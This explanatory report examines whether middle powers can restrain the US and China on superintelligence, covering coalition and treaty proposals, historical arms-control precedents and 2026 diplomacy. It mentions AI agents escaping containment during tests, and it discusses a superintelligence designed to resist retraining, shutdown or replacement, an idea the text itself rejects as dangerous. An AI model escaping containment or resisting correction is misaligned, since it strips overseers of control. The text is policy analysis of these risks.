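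The escaped agents may be an easier case. The Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, so the White House would find it harder to call a similar European investigation an attack on American business. The European Commission could also settle for binding commitments on how the two companies contain their models during tests. The companies could agree to these without conceding that the Act covers research. They would also find it hard to limit better containment to Europe, because an agent that escapes in California can attack a computer anywhere.

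## Could a coalition of middle powers restrain the superpowers?

No middle power has yet tried to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence. Under a draft agreement published in late 2025, a group of middle powers would try to do so together, using trade restrictions, sanctions and, in extreme cases, force.

### Escaping the Vassal's Wager

The proposal builds on an earlier forecast by the same group, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which assumes that the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. That country's lead then grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage. In the forecast, the race ends in one of three ways: a superpower wins, AI escapes human control, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks while it still can.

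A middle power that cannot win the AI race could ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the forecast calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower avoids a devastating war, keeps control of its AI, wins the race, and then chooses to respect a country that can no longer resist it. Even if each of these had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the wager would have only about a 24% chance of success.

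Members of the proposed coalition would accept limits on their own AI development and inspections to enforce them. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement crossed its red lines in AI research, the members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would all act at once, so the target would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group. As a last resort, the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence.

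The agreement would take effect only once its signatories represented at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Governments could therefore sign early without confronting a superpower alone.

As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside. The drafters predict a tipping point at which either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, because the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone. Each would then have a reason to join before the other.

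The superpower that is behind, currently China, would have the stronger reason to join, since it would be giving up a race it expected to lose. The tipping point might therefore require America's allies to side with China against the United States, which would be very hard for Japan or Poland to accept.

Superpowers might also want to stop for their own reasons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs behind an American race for superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals that care about survival might go to war to stop the United States from building it. The developers could also lose control of the AI, and the power it gave them could undermine democracy at home. Leaders who accepted this argument would need much less pressure from a coalition.

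### Who could reach both thresholds?

The table uses rough figures for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates. The "rich group" is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| Rich group | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Rich group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
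| Rich group, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

Rich countries can easily reach the GDP threshold, but they need populous partners to reach the population threshold, and India is by far the most useful one. Without India, they would need at least four other large countries. Most of those have played little part in AI governance so far and would have to be persuaded that superintelligence deserves attention ahead of more immediate problems. If the coalition relied on India, Washington or Beijing could push it below the population threshold by winning over the Indian government alone.

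The EU would be a difficult member too. Its sanctions need the agreement of all 27 governments, so any one of them could stop the EU from imposing a penalty the coalition had promised.

GDP and population are also poor measures of leverage over AI. Taiwan has less than 1% of the world's GDP or population, so it would barely count towards the thresholds, despite its hold on chipmaking. The EU and India could trigger the agreement alone, but they would control few of the chip industry's chokepoints apart from lithography. They could still close their markets to American AI companies, though a chip shortage would weaken that threat.

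### Starting with Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China, the two countries a middle-power coalition would have to pressure, agree first and then use their influence to bring in everyone else. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues want the superpowers to go first because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, whereas if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

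The proposed treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²² calculations and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit.

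That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years, and the 16 chips could do in nine days what had once taken them two years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods. This is its most intrusive part, because governments would have to keep track of several thousand researchers.

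The treaty might stop the race, but two governments would still decide for everyone. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Each country could veto decisions, and only the council could amend the text. Other members could suggest amendments, which the council could ignore, and could join its discussions if invited.

Some middle powers could bargain for more. Scher and colleagues expect the council to admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, and MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as important participants because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan might not need to sign, since it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

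MIRI doesn't think every country has to join at the start. Members would control the supply of advanced chips, so countries outside would struggle to replace their chips as they wore out. Members would also get supervised access to compute, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. This seems plausible if both superpowers join, but without them, the countries outside would already have most of the world's chips.

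The two proposals could work together, since the coalition proposal suggests MIRI's inspection rules as a model for its own. Middle powers would apply the pressure, and MIRI's treaty would specify what every party had to do. But Scher and colleagues concede that neither superpower is yet worried enough to sign.

### Binding a superintelligence

Forethought proposes a fallback in case the race continues. Middle powers would first stay economically and militarily useful to the United States. They would then use the influence this gives them, while it lasts, to make sure that any American superintelligence would refuse to help subdue other countries.

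The United States could still become extremely rich and defend itself. It would give up only the ability to conquer or control others, which most Americans may not want. In return, other countries would trade with it and have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Their citizens could end up rich and free even if their governments mattered much less.

Even if the United States agreed and trained its AI to refuse such orders, a later president could have it retrained, switch it off or build a new one without the restriction. Congress could change the law, and the army could destroy the data centres. For the restriction to hold against a determined government, the AI would need the power to defeat all these attempts. Americans would have to permanently hand over military and political power to a system they could no longer correct, which Forethought admits might seem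 insane to them.

Foreign inspectors could perhaps check how developers had trained the AI, but they would then have to work out whether any combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. The inspectors would also have to be sure that nobody had hidden a second, unrestricted superintelligence.

Even a perfectly verified system would be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake. An AI that could stop a president from removing its rules could also stop people from correcting any rule that turned out to be bad. It would protect middle powers from American domination by giving the AI power over everyone, including Americans.

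A weaker version seems more promising. Forethought suggests that middle powers start now by asking to see the rules that govern powerful AI systems in the US government and arguing that military AI should obey international law. This restriction would work a little like an officer's duty to refuse illegal orders. A president could still have the AI retrained, but that would take time and involve people who might object or leak the plan.

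Forethought also warns that the United States will have less reason to accept any of this as its lead grows. That is a reason to ask for modest commitments early, even though they would be easier to break.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Small countries have sometimes changed the rules for weapons they did not have. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the United Nations to act against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ireland had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear industry. Opposition politicians complained that a "tiny country" should not involve itself in such matters and would only annoy its friends.

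The United States wanted to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and American diplomats initially opposed Aiken's plan, according to the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. Aiken withdrew his draft resolution and settled for a vote on one paragraph, which said that more nuclear states would make peace and disarmament harder. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* says he returned every year with a new resolution and won American support in 1961, after John F. Kennedy became president.

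The Irish prepared that last attempt carefully. According to *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential report by an Irish diplomat (Ronan, 1961), they showed their draft to both sides in the Cold War before the session began. They moved a reference to inspections to a less prominent place to satisfy the Soviet Union, and left out the question of American weapons stationed in allied countries. When El Salvador proposed adding three words, Aiken refused because other delegations had already seen the text. France still could not vote for it, so the Irish arranged for the committee to approve it without a vote. A Swedish resolution that did raise the question of weapons on allied territory also passed, but the United States, Britain and ten other countries voted against it.

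The major powers then negotiated for seven years (The Irish Times, *How Ireland sowed seeds for nuclear disarmament*). In 1968 Ireland became the first country to sign the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries had nuclear weapons when it took effect, and four more have acquired them since (The Irish Times, *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time*, 2025). The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries far lower than it would otherwise have been, though American security guarantees also helped.

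Aiken succeeded largely because the superpowers stood to gain. The treaty let them keep their nuclear weapons while discouraging other countries from getting them. An exact equivalent for AI would reserve frontier models for the United States and China and block new competitors, which is almost the opposite of what the proposed coalition wants. The Irish example gives more hope for a limited agreement that both superpowers already partly want, such as one to keep dangerous models away from terrorists.

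### Banning weapons without the great powers

To ban landmines, Canada and its partners negotiated outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a treaty. In 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting Ottawa Convention, but China, Russia and the United States did not join.

The ban still seems to have influenced the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that for more than two decades the country produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and spent more than anyone else on clearing mines. The United States also gave no such mines to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Military and domestic political reasons may explain some of this restraint. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would allow wider use of the mines.

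By then the convention was losing members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. The convention does not let a country at war withdraw until the war ends (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026), so Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations instead, which other members rejected. The five countries that left feared a Russian attack and withdrew while they legally could. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest figure since 2020.

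The countries that left the landmine ban were those most threatened by a rival outside it. A ban on superintelligence would be even more vulnerable to withdrawals, because members would fear falling permanently behind. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender its AI chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack its AI projects after it left. Poland would probably never have joined the landmine ban on comparable terms.

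A landmine ban is also more useful than a superintelligence ban when only some countries join. If Finland destroys its mines, nobody can step on them, whatever Russia does. But a Finnish promise not to build superintelligence would not reduce the danger from an American or Chinese project.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons already faces that problem. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons as unacceptable as landmines once seemed, but that could take decades, and so far no nuclear state has given up a weapon because of the treaty.

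Ireland had no means of punishing anyone, and neither the landmine campaigners nor the supporters of the nuclear ban threatened sanctions against a superpower. The method in the superintelligence agreement is therefore arguably untested, but the closest precedent is discouraging. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, even though the great powers supported the sanctions and North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's.

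### Retaliation, timing and war

Washington would not have to retaliate against the whole coalition. It could offer India a trade deal, threaten German cars with tariffs and remind Japan that it relies on American defense. Suppose the coalition needed ten members and each independently had a 90% chance of resisting such pressure for a year. The chance that all ten would resist is 35%. A larger coalition could still work after losing some members, but each departure would leave the others with a larger share of the burden.

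A defender of the proposal accepts that the first version did not deal with this problem and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. He thinks governments would hold out if they believed superintelligence would, even in the best case, destroy their countries. He is probably right, but few governments hold that belief today, and heavy penalties would discourage the undecided from signing.

Timing is a harder problem. If sanctions cost a superpower 5% of its output each year and it expects superintelligence in 20 years, it would expect to lose a full year's output in total. If it expects superintelligence in three years, the loss is only 15% of a year's output, which it might accept in exchange for world dominance. Other governments are most likely to take superintelligence seriously when it looks close, which is when sanctions would be least likely to work.

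If a superpower ignores sanctions, the drafters would fall back on the self-defence clause, which could start the war that the coalition exists to prevent. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself warns that a country falling behind might attack the leader, and the clause would give more countries a declared reason to do so. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, and Forethought recommends keeping the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack as a source of bargaining power, with no intention of using it. A nuclear threat could deter an invasion, but it's hard to believe as a way to stop a research programme, because a country that carried it out would be destroyed in return.

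MIRI's treaty also permits cyber attacks and air strikes as a last resort. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents, but in both cases powerful countries attacked much weaker ones.

Supporters can reply that an uncontrolled race might be even more likely to end in war, and that announcing red lines in advance reduces the risk of misunderstanding. Both points have some force, but they are better arguments for clear rules and early negotiations than for giving dozens of governments a right to attack.

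### Leicht's case for national interests

Anton Leicht thinks that AI safety advocates should give up on all plans for a coalition of middle powers to restrain the superpowers. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he discusses a paper by two campaigning organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, that appears to be the coalition proposal. He calls it "admirably honest" about what restraining a superpower would take, but he sees its strategy as all-or-nothing, with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects.

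He also criticizes milder efforts, including the EU's AI Act and a call at the United Nations for red lines on AI. He expects the US government to protect its companies from burdensome foreign rules, and thinks foreign pressure makes American politicians more hostile to AI safety in general. Such pressure also hurts advocates at home, because they appear to be spending their country's limited influence on the rest of the world.

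Leicht would rather have them help middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and avoid mass poverty if AI shifts income to American companies. The United States could tax those companies and support people who lost their jobs, but Canada or Italy could not tax most of the profits. He also argues that desperate governments might use their position in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development, even if doing so would be ruinous for their own countries, and that helping them adapt would make a conflict less likely.

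A Canadian reader supports this advice in *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, writing that the essay offered a vision suited to what a middle power can do. The only other way to contribute had seemed to the reader to be a job at an American organisation.

Leicht is right that a government will find it easier to pay for cyber defence than to risk a trade war for humanity's sake, but he understates what outsiders can do. Without threatening anybody, British testers have found flaws that American developers then fixed. Aiken's opponents also told him that he was wasting his country's goodwill on other people's problems, but he persisted and succeeded once a new American president took office.

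National and global interests also overlap more than Leicht suggests. Preventing human extinction is in Canada's interest, even if Canada would bear the burden of a benefit that everyone shares. Better cyber defences would protect Canadians from criminals who use AI, but would do little for them if an American or Chinese developer lost control of a superintelligence.

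## Will middle powers act together?

A joint AI laboratory, a bargaining bloc of chip suppliers and a treaty against superintelligence would all depend on several governments keeping their promises even when one of them could do better by leaving. Economists call this a collective-action problem, and it can ruin a project that would benefit everyone in it.

### Why a worthwhile project can fall apart

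Suppose five countries plan a shared AI project. Each must pay 10, and the project works only if at least four stay to the end. If it works, each country that stayed gets a benefit of 16, a net gain of 6. If it fails, those that stayed lose their 10. A superpower that dislikes the project then offers one member a private deal worth 8, such as cheap access to frontier models, if it leaves.

If the member has paid nothing yet, it should accept, because 8 is more than 6. The project can survive with four countries but not with three, and the superpower can make a second offer. Two private deals worth 16 in total would then end a project worth a combined 30 to its members.

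The result changes if every country has to pay its 10 in advance and can't get it back. A country that leaves then gets 8 − 10 = −2. The other members could also agree to punish any country that leaves, for example with tariffs that cost it 4.

| Choice | If the project works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | −10 |
| Leave, having paid nothing | 8 | 8 |
| Leave after paying 10 in advance | −2 | −2 |
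| Leave, having paid nothing, and suffer a penalty of 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a deposit or a penalty, a country does better by leaving even if it is certain the project will work. With the deposit, it does better by staying if it thinks the project has more than a 50% chance of working. With only the penalty, that chance has to be above 87.5%. The penalty is also less reliable than the table suggests because, unlike the deposit, it requires other countries to act, and they have little reason to start a trade dispute over a project that has just collapsed.

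Neither device removes the need for trust. A government with no other offer would still need to believe the chance of success was above 62.5% before paying a deposit of 10 for a possible 16.

Brookings proposes a real-world version of the deposit, in which governments, health systems, utilities and armed forces place binding long-term orders with the shared project. The proposal would also let members keep their partnerships with American and Chinese companies, provided they did not divert shared assets or undermine the coalition's security. This may matter as much as the deposit, because if the country in the example could take the private deal and stay in the project, it would get 14 and have no reason to leave.

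### From Davos to Montreal

At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney called on middle powers to act together, warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". The audience gave him a standing ovation, according to *Mark Carney's campaign for middle powers* (Dyer, 2026). Citing the saying that politicians campaign in poetry and govern in prose, Dyer judged in September that Carney was still in the poetic phase.

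In February, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on others (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Finland may also take part, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

Carney increasingly focused on Europe. In Dublin in June he spoke of a "third path with impact" and said that Canada and the EU together had more people than the United States or China, according to ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026). That is true of the United States, but China has about three times as many people as Canada and the EU combined. In September he told the European Parliament that the response to the current "geopolitical rupture" needed a new dimension, in a speech published as *Why I Believe Canada's Future Lies with Europe* (Carney, 2026).

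Before the Canada–EU summit in Montreal, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged both sides to outline a Middle Power Charter. *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) compares it to the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Roosevelt and Churchill set out principles for the postwar world, and proposes adding an "AI Alliance for Middle Powers". Each country would keep enough computing power, models and skilled people to run its essential services. Members would share research, large computing facilities and technical standards, so that a business could move from one trusted supplier to another without rebuilding its software.

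Tapscott points out that Canada could still function if the alliance fell apart. That independence would make joining safer but also make leaving easier, since a departing country would keep its own systems. He accepts that middle powers cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop. They could apply common rules to their own companies and use their combined economic weight to seek wider agreements.

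At the summit on 30 October, the leaders launched an "Alliance for the Future", which the European Council's *Joint Statement* (2026) describes as a "common prosperity and economic security space". They announced more than twenty measures and said that Canada would become the EU's first associate member, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026). Nobody has yet defined associate membership, and the two sides will spend the coming months doing so. Chatham House's *'Coupling without fusion'* (2026) had already pointed to the risk of antagonising the countries waiting to become full members.

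Scott (2026), in *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray*, found that only three of the technology measures had moved beyond proposals: a digital trade agreement, a pact between competition authorities and Canada's membership of Europe's supercomputing programme. The trade agreement had not yet taken effect. He lists no charter among the results. The two sides also promised to work towards recognising each other's AI safety assessments. Doing so would let a developer satisfy both with one set of tests, which would make a shared standard cheaper to follow.

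### Where the money is

Canada's membership in the supercomputing programme gives its researchers and companies access to the German supercomputer Jupiter. The Logic reports that the EU and seven member states had earlier committed €1.5 billion to computing infrastructure, and that Germany's SAP and Canada's Cohere are jointly selling AI models and applications to businesses.

The other large sums, the funding for EFAI and the public money planned for AI gigafactories, are nearly all European. Even with the €1.5 billion added, they come to about 3% of Leicht's estimate of the cost of a joint frontier model.

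The EU may find it easier than other groups to raise shared money because its members already pay into a common budget that they can't easily leave. This budget works somewhat like the advance payment in the example. Canada, Japan and South Korea have no such arrangement with one another. Scott thinks members of a wider alliance would have to invest potentially tens of billions of dollars and accept shared technical and regulatory standards that could be hard to put into national law.

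### Signing is cheaper than paying

Middle powers have also tried to influence frontier developers directly. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

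The signatories included Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, a wider range than most plans for a middle-power coalition assume. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign that day.

Six governments signed the Paris Call on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or xAI. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

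The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism seems fair, because a promise to follow national standards adds little in countries that have hardly any for frontier models, and companies have weakened voluntary promises before. Comparable test results would still be useful, particularly to countries that can't afford to test models themselves.

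Both documents remained open to new signatures, so the missing countries may still sign. But the governments that signed risked very little, because neither document required them to give up American chips or models, or to punish a country that ignored the call.

### Pax Silica and its Chinese rival

Several middle powers have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and models. It had 24 signatories by late June 2026. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the EU joined in June after initial opposition from France. The Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) reports that India has joined too.

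Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of the initiative, calls it flexible and says he wants "tangible projects". His examples in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) include $50 million to help Panama introduce an AI logistics platform and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The projects are small, but each goes to a particular country, much like the private deal in the example. Members also have good reasons of their own to take part, since a group with other sources of minerals and chips would be harder for China to coerce than the Netherlands was in the Nexperia dispute.

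A country could join both Pax Silica and a middle-power coalition unless Washington insisted on exclusivity, which it may have considered doing. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. According to Brookings, officials wrote in the draft that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment, and that a signatory could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, and the department declined to comment.

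Brookings says the immediate target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. But the drafters did not name China, and their wording could equally cover an independent project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Such a rule would turn Pax Silica from an extra benefit into a rival offer. In the example, members would again have to choose between 6 and 8, when they could have had both, for a total of 14.

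Kazakhstan, a founding member of the Chinese organisation, had also signed Pax Silica, and in September its president signed the call for control of frontier models. It evidently saw no need to choose between China and the United States. Countries with closer ties to the United States might be more cautious, since Washington could hurt them more.

The superpowers have also begun to discuss AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Middle powers took no part in these talks. Some of them might still welcome an agreement between Washington and Beijing, even with no say in what it covered, because it could slow a dangerous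 race more than any declaration signed in Paris.

### What the sceptics say

The columnist Gideon Rachman compares the Shenzhen summit, which also included Vladimir Putin, to the Yalta conference of 1945, where three leaders settled much of Europe's future without most of the countries concerned. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he says the three presidents agreed on nothing important and calls the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling". He thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

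Carney starts from the same dependence and concludes that middle powers should act together. The two views are compatible, because dependence gives countries a reason to cooperate but also lets a superpower offer larger rewards to countries that leave a coalition and make stronger threats against those that stay. If Rachman is right that AI will deepen this dependence, a coalition will be harder to hold together in five years than it is now.

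Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at Chatham House, argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (Newman, 2026) that Carney has misidentified the main actors in great-power competition, which are no longer states. She notes that Nvidia's market value lies between the annual GDPs of Germany and Japan, and that Trump invited a large group of chief executives to his state dinner for Xi in September.

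The comparison with GDP exaggerates Nvidia's power. Market value reflects a company's expected profits over many years, while GDP measures one year of a country's output. A company also can't levy taxes or raise an army, and Washington showed in June that it could still command Anthropic. Newman's argument is stronger for middle powers, which have much less authority over AI companies. Middle powers' best results so far, such as the flaws that British testers found, came from working with developers. A coalition that dealt only with governments would leave out the people who decide how to train and test the models.

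A more serious problem is that middle powers want different things. The EU wants to be less exposed to American pressure, but many of its members also want American support against Russia, and its members could not at first agree even on whether to join Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops, have stronger reasons to worry about China. Brookings notes that they also have unresolved disputes with each other over trust and technology transfer. India can bargain with both superpowers on its own, so it would give up more by committing to a group. The Gulf states need American chips for their largest AI projects.

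The signatures of 2026 reflect some of these differences. Japan, South Korea and India joined Pax Silica, but none was among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris Call. They may have had unrelated reasons for their absence, and signing either document would not have been hostile to Washington. Still, a coalition would badly need all three, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain and India for its population.

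### The case for British coordination

Chatham House (2026) concluded in March that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible", and advised governments to prepare for an AI crisis that might make it possible. A small crisis of this sort came that summer, when AI agents escaped, and the leaders who signed the September call cited incidents of this kind. The crisis apparently led to a joint text within weeks, but not yet to a joint institution or budget.

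By October Chatham House had become more hopeful. Its *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help them do so. Britain's AI Security Institute knows more about testing frontier models than almost any other public body, and could easily share useful test results with partners. Britain is also outside the EU and is not a natural member of the rival Chinese organisation, which might make it an acceptable host for countries as different as Japan, India and Canada.

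But Britain signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call at first, which is an awkward start for a coordinator. It also relies heavily on American intelligence and technology, so its partners might wonder how long it would resist if the United States objected.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, recommends that Britain use its presidency of the G20 to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and says this effort needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 includes both superpowers as well as India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, so no country would have to choose a bloc to attend. But it works by consensus, so either superpower can block an agreement. Britain could probably make more progress with narrow proposals that both already partly accept, such as sharing reports of escaped AI agents, than with limits on training.

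### Cooperation under pressure

Middle-power cooperation on AI has not yet faced much pressure. The European Commission signed the September call about five weeks after Reuters reported on the draft State Department letter, and the EU launched its alliance with Canada six weeks after that. The letter did not stop either step, but Washington may never have sent it, and neither step took away anything the United States would have fought to keep.

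Airbus, which Brookings cites as a model of shared industrial policy, went through much harder tests. Britain left the project in 1969, a year after Rolls-Royce won a large contract to supply engines to the American planemaker Lockheed. West Germany took on a larger share of the costs, a British company kept making the wings as a subcontractor, and Britain rejoined in 1979. In 2019 the United States put tariffs on aircraft from the Airbus countries in a dispute over subsidies. The partners stayed together, and both sides suspended their tariffs in 2021.

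Airbus survived the early departure because another member was willing to pay more. By the time of the American tariffs, the partners had factories in several countries and thousands of orders, which a departing government could not take with it. An AI coalition would probably face the strongest American pressure in its first few years, before it had built anything comparable.
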